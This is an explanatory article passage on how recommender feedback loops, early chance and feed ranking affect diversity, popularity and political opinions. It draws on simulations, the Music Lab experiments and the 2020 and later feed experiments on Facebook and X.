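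When each simulated recommender was trained only once, after 50 rounds, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back to the ideal level. When the recommenders were retrained in each of 90 rounds, all except the random one made users more similar than the ideal system did, and the excess kept growing without making users any better off. The users who enjoyed their choices least generally resembled their nearest neighbours the most. Tastes never changed in the simulation, so all the extra similarity came from what the system showed people.

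### More variety with recommendations, less over time

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues have since run two larger studies, both starting from real purchase histories. In the first, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), 2,191 simulated Amazon customers shop for two years among 1,561 product categories. Each customer makes as many purchases each day as in the real data, but the simulation determines what she buys. She picks from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise she chooses for herself from a set of general best-sellers (40%), her own most frequent purchases (40%) and things she has never bought (20%). The recommender retrains every month.

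The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 as they concentrate on a single item. They calculated it for each customer and for all customers together. When adoption rose from 0 to 100%, the average individual coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, so each customer's purchases became more even. But for most recommenders, purchases across all customers became more concentrated. For example, suppose Ana buys mostly flour and Dev buys mostly guitar strings. If both start buying the same best-selling vitamins because the system recommends them, each has a more varied basket, but vitamins make up a larger share of all purchases.

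The second study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), adds the music service Last.fm and tracks diversity month by month. It uses eight recommenders and data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. At the end of two years, individual diversity was again generally higher at higher adoption rates, although some recommenders on Amazon showed a slight dip at intermediate rates. But at every fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell from month to month.

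These results are compatible because one compares customers with and without recommendations, while the other compares each group with itself over time. Suppose the average Gini coefficient starts at 0.5 without recommendations and 0.4 with them, and rises by 0.1 in both groups over two years, to 0.6 and 0.5. Customers with recommendations still have more even baskets, but both groups' baskets have become less even. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that adoption mainly sets the starting level and hardly affects the trend.

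The downward trend is probably only partly due to recommenders. The simulations included an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows recommendations, and the researchers report a decline at all rates. The rule for how customers choose by themselves probably contributes, because it draws 40% of the options from their own most frequent purchases and so favours repetition.

The individual measure is also limited because it covers only items a person has consumed at least once. Someone who buys coffee and batteries five times each gets the same perfect score as someone who buys ten different things once. On Last.fm, the recommender SpectralCF improved individual scores even though listeners mostly redistributed their attention among artists they already knew.

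The effects on the whole population vary much more between recommenders and datasets:

| As adoption rises from 0 to 100% | Amazon, first study | Amazon, second study | Last.fm, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity across all users | Falls for most recommenders, by up to 28% | Generally falls; SpectralCF's Gini coefficient rises from 0.71 to 0.95 | Changes little |
| Similarity between users | From a rise of 110% (LightGCN) to a fall of 33% (NeuMF) | More than doubles for three recommenders | Rises by at most about 15% |

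LightGCN had such a strong effect because it recommended only the 20 most popular items. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the first study, spread extra purchases over the whole catalogue, although the extra niche sales came mainly from people who had bought those items before. On Last.fm, 366 listeners had 9,254 artists to choose from, and their histories overlapped much less to begin with. Feedback loops can therefore make people much more alike when the catalogue is small and the recommender favours best-sellers, but they don't always make people alike.

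### From simulated shoppers to real platforms

A simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce homogenisation, but not that a real platform meets those assumptions. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers ignore prices and have no brand loyalty or appetite for novelty. They also expect retraining frequency to matter, and their system retrains monthly, far less often than LinkedIn's or Yandex's. The simulation also fixes the number of purchases in advance, so a bored customer cannot leave.

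Most of the simulated recommenders are also older and simpler than those that large companies now use, and this could matter a great deal. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix data and a model of viewers' choices to estimate what would happen if the company replaced its present system:

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in diversity of viewing |
|---|---|---|
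| Random recommendations | −16% | Minimal improvement |
| Most popular titles | −12% | Large fall |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | Large fall |

These estimates suggest that viewing is almost as diverse with a modern recommender as with random recommendations, and much more diverse than with the matrix factorisation used in many simulations. The researchers checked their model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly varied how prominently it displayed different kinds of titles. However, the estimates compare different systems rather than following one system through years of retraining, which is when the harm appears in the simulations.

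Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, explain why such long-run evidence is scarce. The title refers to the process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other, of which the recommender's feedback loop is the main example. The available data usually show what users chose but not what the system had recommended, and outside researchers rarely know when a company retrained its model. To separate the loop's effect from other changes, they would need the choices, recommendations and retraining dates for the same users over many rounds. They could then measure, for instance, how the variety of people's purchases changes with each retraining.

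### Amplifying one person's tastes

The feedback loops described so far run through data from all users. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) study a loop that runs through a single person's user state, with the item vectors held fixed. The system predicts how likely the user is to like each item, shows her the items with higher predicted likelihoods more often, and updates her vector based on her reactions.

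The key assumption is that exposure strengthens the leanings a user already has. If the system predicts a 60% chance that she will like a video, the true chance might be 62%. By the time the prediction reaches 62%, the true chance is perhaps 64%. For items with a predicted chance below 50%, the true chance is slightly below the prediction and keeps falling. The predictions never catch up, and the researchers prove that the expected update lengthens the user's vector at every step. The only resting point is a vector of zeros, where every prediction is 50%, and even a slight leaning moves the user away from it.

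In the simulations, this made users almost certain to like some items and dislike the rest. Users with some initial interest in problematic content saw more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Updating the user's vector more slowly weakened the effect.

Changing the learning rate was not feasible on Facebook's live video recommender, so the researchers tested a simpler remedy. They selected users for whom more than 25% of the videos they saw in a week probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For the treated users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The test ran for three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group. Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline nudity at first, but the treated group saw progressively less than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

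So a company can redirect the loop for tens of thousands of people with one rule, without any of them deciding to behave differently. The test changed how the system used the shared model's predictions for the treated users but left the model's learned parameters alone, so it is only indirect evidence of what would happen if the company trained the model differently. It also did not measure anyone's tastes. The widening gap is what we would expect if preferences amplify themselves, but lowering the videos' scores also directly reduces how many of them the treated users see.

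Whether exposure works this way is an open question. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that exposure makes people dislike an item more if they already disliked it, whereas in Lankireddy and colleagues' model it makes such items more appealing. If most people react to exposure in the same way, however, their changes in preference will not cancel out in the pooled data, and the item vectors that Kalimeris and colleagues hold fixed will also change.

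### Quick reactions as a common pattern

Users may not endorse the patterns they have in common. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) defines functional misalignment as a mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise for and the human goals that the predictions are meant to serve. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more consistent across users. The algorithm therefore learns to trigger these reactions, and the feedback loop reinforces that learning. Lerman uses this to explain problems as different as political hostility and poor body image among teenagers.

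Part of the argument follows from how averages work. Suppose an angry headline raises everyone's chance of clicking by 5 percentage points, while considered interest in the subject raises it by 20 points for half the users and lowers it by 20 points for the other half. Considered interest has four times as much effect on each person, but its effects cancel in the average, so the average rises by 5 points because of the anger alone. The angrier version would therefore win an A/B test.

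A personalised model with a separate number for the subject, however, learns not only the average but also who is interested and who is not, and that difference is much larger than the effect of the anger. The argument is therefore strongest where one setting applies to everybody, such as the weights in a ranking formula or the choice between two versions of a system. It is weaker for tastes that a sizeable group shares, such as wanting to learn the guitar.

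The claim about consistency also needs evidence. Lerman's conceptual paper reports no new data and supports the claim by citing *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's general book on human judgement. Considered judgements can be widely shared too, such as wanting to sleep more or follow an election, which millions of people do. And quick reactions can differ, since a video of a spider attracts some people and repels others. Researchers could test the claim by asking users which recommendations they were glad to have seen and checking whether those answers vary more from person to person than clicks do.

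The claim about frequency is better supported. Every view or skip produces a record, while few users press buttons such as "Not interested". Even if considered judgements were as consistent across users as quick reactions, a model trained on these records would learn mainly from quick reactions, because there are many more of them.

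## When early chance decides the outcome

A newly uploaded video has no pattern of shared behaviour for retraining to preserve. A small audience sees it first, and their reactions help determine how many people see it next. Chance reactions would largely cancel out over millions of viewers, but the system acts on the early ones before that many people have watched. The growth of the video's audience is therefore path-dependent, meaning that its final size depends on chance events along the way as well as on what people like.

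### Pólya's urn

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, is a simple process of this kind. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the colours stand for two new videos and each added ball is a view, the chance that the next viewer gets a particular video equals that video's share of the balls in the urn.

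After two draws, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, any particular order of k red and n − k blue draws has the probability

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, and multiplying the two expressions gives 1/(n + 1), whatever the value of k. Every number of red draws from 0 to n is therefore equally likely. In the long run, red's share settles down, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability.

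Independent choices produce a much more predictable split than draws from the urn. If 10,000 people each toss a coin, the share of heads falls between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. After 10,000 draws from the urn, the share of red draws falls in that range only about 2% of the time.

If the first draw is red, the urn contains two red balls and one blue, and red's expected long-run share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Later draws don't change this share on average, because each adds a red ball with probability equal to red's current share. The chance that red ends up ahead rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Later draws also matter less individually. Drawing red instead of blue on draw m raises red's expected long-run share by 1/(m + 2), which is 33 percentage points for the first draw and 0.1 for the thousandth.

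The urn preserves leads on average, whereas the two-item loop described earlier shrinks or widens them. In a more detailed simulation, *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) gave one brand of make-up remover a little extra exposure in the first two rounds. The brand collected more total likes than it did in an otherwise identical run without the boost, and the gap kept growing after the boost ended.

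### Eight versions of a music market

Researchers can test whether luck helps make a song a hit by letting separate groups choose from the same songs. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

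The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in random positions. In the second, the website sorted them by downloads, as a simple recommender might. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, compare the two:

| In worlds with download counts | Random positions | Sorted by downloads |
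|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among participants who saw no download counts. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. In his book *Bit by Bit*, Salganik gives the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52Metro, which came first in one world and 40th in another.

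The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. Unpredictability was higher with download counts than without them in both runs. Sorting the songs raised it by about 50%, although that increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

Quality limited the effect of luck. Salganik and colleagues measured each song's appeal by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. They found that the most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The shares of the most appealing songs varied most between worlds, so even a good song was far from sure of becoming a hit.

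A later analysis of the same data, *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), helps explain how the worlds diverged. It found that other people's choices affected which songs participants tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A recommender could therefore produce similar differences just by controlling what people come across, even if it never displayed a count.

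### One random vote

Music Lab shows that chance can make whole markets diverge, but not how much a single action contributes. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of a single vote on a news site where users vote comments up or down. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers randomly gave new comments one up-vote, one down-vote or no extra vote, so the extra vote contained no information about a comment's quality.

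The up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains that comments that started with a down-vote attracted more down-votes than untouched comments, but also more up-votes, and their final scores were not significantly different. Muchnik and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for positive ratings combined with higher turnout, since both kinds of extra vote led more people to vote.

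Readers could rescue these comments because they could still see them. A recommender may respond to a bad first reaction by no longer showing the video, so other viewers can't offset that reaction with better ones. The asymmetry on the news site may therefore not hold for recommenders, where early bad luck could last as long as early good luck.

### The first viewers of a new video

Engineers call the difficulty of recommending items that have little data the cold start problem. Instagram describes its approach in *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025). The system shows each new reel, or short video, to the creator's followers and to a small audience of other people it predicts will enjoy it. The best-performing reels go to a slightly wider audience, the best of those to a wider one still, and so on. Instagram advises creators to "embrace unpredictability".

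A small audience provides little evidence of a new video's appeal. Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024) report in *Epinet for Content Cold Start* that only about 1% of recommendations on Facebook Reels lead to a like. Suppose that a system promotes a new video if at least 1.5% of its test audience like it, and that an ordinary video appeals to 1% of viewers and a better one to 2%.

| Test audience | Likes needed | Ordinary video passes | Better video passes | Chance that one viewer decides the better video's fate |
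|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 26% | 60% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 8% | 90% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 150 | Almost never | Almost always | 1 in 43,000 |

With 100 viewers, the better video fails four times in ten, and any one viewer has a 27% chance of casting the deciding like. Real systems also use signals such as watch time, which every viewer supplies, so they can learn more from 100 viewers than the system in this example can.

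A video can also be unlucky in who sees it first. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), who work on short videos at Google, warn in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* that a badly matched first audience can hold back a video's later distribution. Their system estimates the share of viewers a new video satisfies, and such an estimate changes rapidly over the first few hundred showings. The system doesn't show the video to anyone whose predicted chance of satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the estimate.

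Suppose a video has satisfied 6 of its first 20 viewers. The system adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives an estimated satisfaction rate of 7/22, or 32%. Because this estimate is very uncertain, the cut-off is only 12%, and a viewer with a 20% predicted chance of being satisfied still sees the video. After 60 successes in 200 showings, the cut-off is 24%, and the system no longer shows the video to viewers with that predicted chance. In a live test, the filter reduced trial showings of new videos by 20%, while the number of videos that became available for general recommendation rose by 10%.

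Meta has tested a method that gives early viewers more influence over who sees a video next. *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) first shows a new video to the creator's social connections, then to people whose vectors resemble those of the early viewers who engaged with it. New videos got 36% more distribution, and the engagement rate did not fall.

### Tipping an outcome without choosing it

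Suppose the creator of the pickling video has a cousin who loves motorcycles. The cousin watches the whole video out of loyalty, so the system offers it to people with vectors like hers, who are mostly motorcycle fans. They skip it, and the video does worse than if she had ignored it. She helped cause the opposite of what she wanted, and she had no way of knowing whose vectors resembled hers.

Even a user who knows which outcome her choice favors may not get that outcome. Drawing red first from Pólya's urn makes red more likely to end up ahead, but blue still does so a quarter of the time. In Music Lab, people who downloaded "Lockdown" early did the same thing in the world where it came first as in the world where it came 40th, and none of them knew that the other worlds existed.

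The random votes come closer to real control. Someone who gives a new comment its first up-vote can expect to raise its final score, which is an exception to the claim that one user cannot direct her effect. But her control extends only to that comment's score, and someone who tries to bury a comment with a down-vote will probably fail. A viewer of a new video has less information. She may be able to tell from a low view count that she is early, but not how close the video is to reaching a wider audience.

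### What wears early luck away

Early luck needs competing items of similar quality to last, and it lasts longest when the system reacts to every response immediately and people rarely look beyond what it shows them. The table shows how much each condition matters by changing the rules of the urn. "Usually" means about two times in three, and the last column compares a first draw of red with a first draw of blue.

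| Change to the urn | Counterpart in a recommender | Long-run share of red | Lasting effect of the first draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each view immediately affects exposure | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | 33 points |
| Start with 50 balls of each colour | Imaginary votes for new items | Usually 45% to 55% | 1 point |
| Make the first 1,000 draws before adding any balls | Updates in batches | Usually 48% to 52% | 0.1 points |
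| Toss a coin for the colour of half the new balls | Users who choose for themselves | 50% | None |
| Add a ball after 60% of red draws but only 50% of blue | A difference in quality | 100% | None |

Updating in batches helps because the system collects many responses before any of them can affect what it shows next. But it also gives more weight to the system's starting assumptions. Roblox, the gaming platform, chooses thumbnails for its games with Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each item, draws one rate at random from each range and shows the item with the highest draw. A common default treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible for a new item. Against an established thumbnail that succeeds 5% of the time, a new one would then win about 95% of the draws until the next update, often two to eight hours later.

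In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues instead set the starting range so that a new thumbnail beats the current best one with a chosen probability, such as 3% or 10%. In a 20-day test on Roblox, this reduced what they call regretted impressions by 21%. In those first hours, the engineers' assumption affects what people see far more than any early user does.

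Thompson sampling also gives unlucky items another chance, unlike the greedy algorithm described earlier. Jeon and colleagues tested an approximate form of it on Facebook for five days, with about 12 million users in each group. Videos that had rarely been shown received many more showings, and the rate of likes on them rose. *Bypassing the Popularity Bias* (2024) describes a more direct remedy, guaranteeing each item a minimum exposure. A special system provides this guarantee, but it supplies only about 40% of the minimum on average because the main recommender soon takes over.

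People can also correct early luck by trying more options. Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version of Music Lab with 2,930 mostly older participants. In worlds with download counts, they listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the earlier experiment. Success seemed less unpredictable, perhaps because every appealing song was heard by enough people, though this run had only two worlds with download counts. Another experiment, *Leading the Herd astray*, reversed the true popularity ranking for some of its 12,207 participants. The false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

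Correction can be slow even when it is certain. If coin tosses decide the colour of half the new balls in the urn, the expected effect of the first draw halves each time the number of balls quadruples. If they decide the colour of only a tenth, the number of balls must grow about a thousandfold for the effect to halve.

A difference in quality can take just as long to show. If red draws add a ball 60% of the time and blue draws 50%, the number of blue balls grows roughly as the number of red balls to the power 5/6, multiplied by a factor that depends on early luck. The ratio of blue to red halves only when the number of red balls has grown 64-fold. If blue draws added a ball only 20% of the time, the ratio would halve before the number of red balls had tripled. A much better video can therefore recover quickly from a bad start, but a slightly better clip of last night's match may not catch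 up before people lose interest in the match.

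## Why individuals and the population can change differently

Early luck can affect people's opinions as well as a video's audience. Suppose a new user's first political recommendations happen to be left-wing posts. She looks at a few, and the system shows her more. A neighbour with the same views happens to start with right-wing posts and gets more of those. If thousands of people drift apart like this, the changes in their opinions may cancel out in a poll.

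The individual change is how far one person's opinion moves. The average change is the mean over everyone, where moves in opposite directions cancel. The change in the distribution is how much the overall spread of opinions differs from before, whoever holds them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate their support for a new tax at 2, 5 and 8 out of ten:

| What happens | New ratings (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Largest individual change | Average change | Distribution |
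|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes more supportive | 3, 6, 9 | 1 | +1 | Shifts up by 1 |
| Ana and Chloe move towards Ben | 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 0 | Narrows |
| Ana and Chloe trade places | 8, 5, 2 | 6 | 0 | Stays the same |

Pollsters who question new people each time can detect the first two changes but not the third, which is the largest for Ana and Chloe. To detect the third, they have to question the same people again.

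### A model in which people trade places

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, show how a recommender could produce the third kind of change. They place opinions and recommended items on the same line, for example from left to right. At each step,

next opinion = α · (starting opinion) + β · (current opinion) + (1 − α − β) · (recommendation)

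Here α measures how attached people remain to their starting views, and β how slowly their current views change. If α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, the recommendation has a weight of 0.2. When a user starts at 0 and the system keeps recommending items at 1, her opinion moves to 0.2, then 0.34, then 0.44, and approaches 0.67. In general, the starting view has a weight of α/(1 − β) in the final opinion, and the recommendation has the rest. In this example, those weights are one third and two thirds.

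The system can observe only users' responses, not their opinions. The closer an item is to a user's opinion, the stronger the response. The system repeats whichever item has had the best response so far and tries a random new one at fixed intervals. In the simplest case, it picks one random item for each user at the start and repeats it forever.

Suppose starting opinions follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the system draws each user's item independently from the same curve. A user who starts at x and receives item u ends at x/3 + 2u/3, so her opinion shifts by ⅔(u − x). The variances of u and x add, so u − x has a standard deviation of √2·σ. The typical individual shift (the root mean square) is therefore ⅔ × √2 × σ, or about 0.94σ.

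The population changes much less. The average opinion stays the same, and the standard deviation of the final opinions is σ × √(1/9 + 4/9), or about 0.75σ. Lanzetti and colleagues measure the change in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest typical shift that could turn the old distribution into the new one. Here it is about 0.25σ. The same distribution would result if everyone moved about a quarter of the way towards the middle, but instead many people pass one another. About 35% end up on the opposite side of the middle from where they started, yet each side still has half the population.

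Individual and population change differ most when people have no lasting attachment to their starting views. As α approaches 0, each person's final opinion approaches the item she received. The items have the same distribution as the starting opinions, so the final distribution is the same as the starting one, and surveying a new sample of people would show no change. But the typical person has moved by 1.41σ, and half the population has changed sides.

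The results depend on how the system recommends. The table compares these two cases with two others, using the same β:

| Recommendations | α | Typical individual shift | Average shift | Shift in the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random item, repeated | 0.1 | 0.94σ | 0 | 0.25σ |
| One random item, repeated | 0 | 1.41σ | 0 | 0 |
| A new random item at every step | 0.1 | 0.72σ | 0 | 0.56σ |
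| One random item, repeated, from a curve centred σ further right | 0.1 | 1.15σ | 0.67σ | 0.71σ |

When each step brings a new item, each person's recommendations largely average out over time. Almost everyone with a strong opinion moves towards the middle, and a survey would show that opinions had become less spread out. In the last row, the recommendations lean the same way for everyone, so most of the change appears in the average. Correlated choices do not cancel in a recommender's training data for the same reason.

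Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated systems that try new items every few steps. When α was small, the settings with the largest individual changes tended to have the smallest changes in the distribution. This pattern weakened as α increased.

In the model, one person's response never affects what another person sees, so the opinion changes cancel out across the population. Lanzetti and colleagues argue that people on a real service would influence one another through the recommender, for example through collaborative filtering, but they leave this to future research. With collaborative filtering, groups of similar users might move together, and a survey might detect more of the change. The researchers also give everyone the same α and β and do not fit the model to real people. Their results show that large individual changes can occur while polls stay stable, but do not establish that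 this happens on real services.

### What an experiment on some feeds measures

To find out how feeds affect real opinions, researchers usually run an A/B test and compare the groups' average survey answers. They can't observe the same person under both feeds, so they don't know the effect on each individual. If a new feed moves half the participants five points to the left and the other half five points to the right, the average effect is zero.

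Researchers can partly check for this by comparing subgroups or measuring how extreme people's opinions are. In the first case of Lanzetti and colleagues' model, for example, the average opinion stays the same, but the average distance from the middle falls by a quarter. In the case where people trade places, neither average changes.

A separate problem is that everyone outside the experiment keeps the old feed. Let Y(own, others) be a person's average outcome, with 0 for the old feed and 1 for the new one:

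- effect of changing a few people's feeds = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)
- effect of changing everyone's feed = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The two differ by Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), which is the effect on someone who already has the new feed of everyone else getting it too. That person's friends may then share different posts, creators may make different posts, and the shared model may learn something different, as in the A/B tests described earlier.

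Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that experiments on individuals can miss effects that arise between people. Their main example is an experiment in which Facebook showed users messages encouraging them to vote in the 2010 US congressional election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) report in *Social influence and political mobilization* that the experiment covered 61 million users and that the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote. Another 280,000 voted because a friend had received a message, which made the total effect almost six times the direct one.

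Short experiments can also mislead. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing the language app Duolingo by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would forget very little, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them little. This is an example of hysteresis, where removing a cause does not undo its effect. A short experiment may even get the direction of an effect wrong. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear.

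Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these problems mostly to make effects look too small. That is plausible if changing other people's feeds pushes a person the same way as changing her own, as happened with voting, but this need not be true of every outcome. They also give an example in which experiments made an effect look too large. Experiments suggested that the notes X's users write to correct misleading posts work well. But a model fitted to data from the 2020 US election predicted that the notes would barely reduce how much misinformation people see, because influential accounts spread posts widely before a note appears. Later observations confirmed that the notes came too late to reduce engagement significantly.

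### The 2020 election studies

Meta and academic researchers together ran the best-known feed experiments, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become less polarised when they see less from those who share their politics. For three months, Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups for about half of the 23,377 participants.

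Posts from like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw and 53.7% of what the control group saw, or 92 views a day compared with 143. More of the posts that replaced them came from politically neutral sources than from sources on the other side. Treated users saw less uncivil language, but they were more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably. They included ideological extremity and affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party relative to one's own. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction. They also made 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as liberals and conservatives, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. This makes it unlikely that large opposite effects on different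 kinds of people cancelled out. Subgroup comparisons would not detect random individual shifts like those in Lanzetti and colleagues' model, but the lack of a detectable change in extremity is evidence against a large change in the spread of opinions.

The participants were about 0.01% of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States. Almost everyone whose posts they saw still had the ordinary feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this probably biased even the estimates of individual effects towards zero, because the posts available to each participant depended on what the algorithm had shown their friends.

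Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure the effects of years of earlier use, and that seeing more like-minded content might polarise people more than seeing less of it depolarises them. They found no sign that the experiment's effect varied with how long people had been on Facebook. This is some evidence against the idea that long use had fixed people's attitudes, but all participants were already users when the experiment began.

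Another of these experiments, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), gave some users of both platforms a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their polarisation and political attitudes did not change detectably. A third experiment showed people fewer reshared posts in their feeds, and *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that this did not reduce polarisation either.

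Even a chronological feed contains posts that friends reshared after an algorithm had recommended them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) adds that the chronological-feed experiment could not measure how ranking algorithms change what people post. A politician who writes angry posts because they spread well has no reason to stop when a few thousand people switch to another feed. Facebook also made temporary emergency changes to its ordinary feed after the election to slow false claims about voter fraud, so the control group did not see the usual feed throughout the experiment.

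These studies are strong evidence that changing one person's feed for a few months around a heated election has little effect on her attitudes. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, concluded from them that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization" in its introduction to an interview with one of the lead researchers, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* But to rule out any role for the algorithm, we would also have to assume that other people's feeds do not matter and that a few months can undo the effects of several years.

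### Experiments on X

Later researchers worked without the platforms' help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, or hostility towards the other party. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved these posts far down the treated group's feeds. In another, with 529 people, it added more of them. The treatment lasted a week in the summer of 2024.

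People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). The researchers estimate that each shift equals at least three years of the long-run change in American attitudes. Both intervals nearly reach zero, but the opposite results of the two experiments support each other. People also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this effect had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

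The results on X may differ from the Facebook results partly because Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly, whatever their source. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all posts from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, and the share of uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. The experiment on X covered only people who saw a fair amount of politics and used X on a computer. Its final survey took place a day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the change in feelings lasts.

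Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the platform's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off:

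| | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No significant change |
| Following conservative activists | More likely | No significant change |
| Affective polarisation and party loyalty | No significant change | No significant change |

The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and those who switched it on began following more conservative activists. These new follows also raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, which was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off does not remove the accounts people already follow, which could explain why switching off had no effect here or in the 2020 studies.

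This is the clearest evidence of hysteresis in these experiments, but it is not conclusive, because the people who switched the algorithm on had earlier chosen the chronological feed and may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The average also hides differences between people, since Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. The shift was visible in the average because the algorithm leaned the same way for most users, as in the last row of the table for Lanzetti and colleagues' model.

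Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest independent experiment so far, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One moved thoughtful posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from reliable sources. Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences.

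An effect this small is compatible with the Facebook results, because Nyhan and colleagues ruled out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues say they cannot use their design to estimate the effect of changing everyone's feed on a platform. They expect it to be larger, because users who became less polarised would share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking. Both predictions are reasonable, but the experiment tested neither.

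### Randomising people or whole communities

Experiments on individuals remain the clearest evidence of cause and effect. According to *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, they support causal conclusions better than surveys that follow people over time, although their results are mixed too. In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest and used X more for news. Simply comparing the two groups' opinions could not have separated the effect of the feed from these differences. Random assignment removes this problem, except for any bias from people dropping out.

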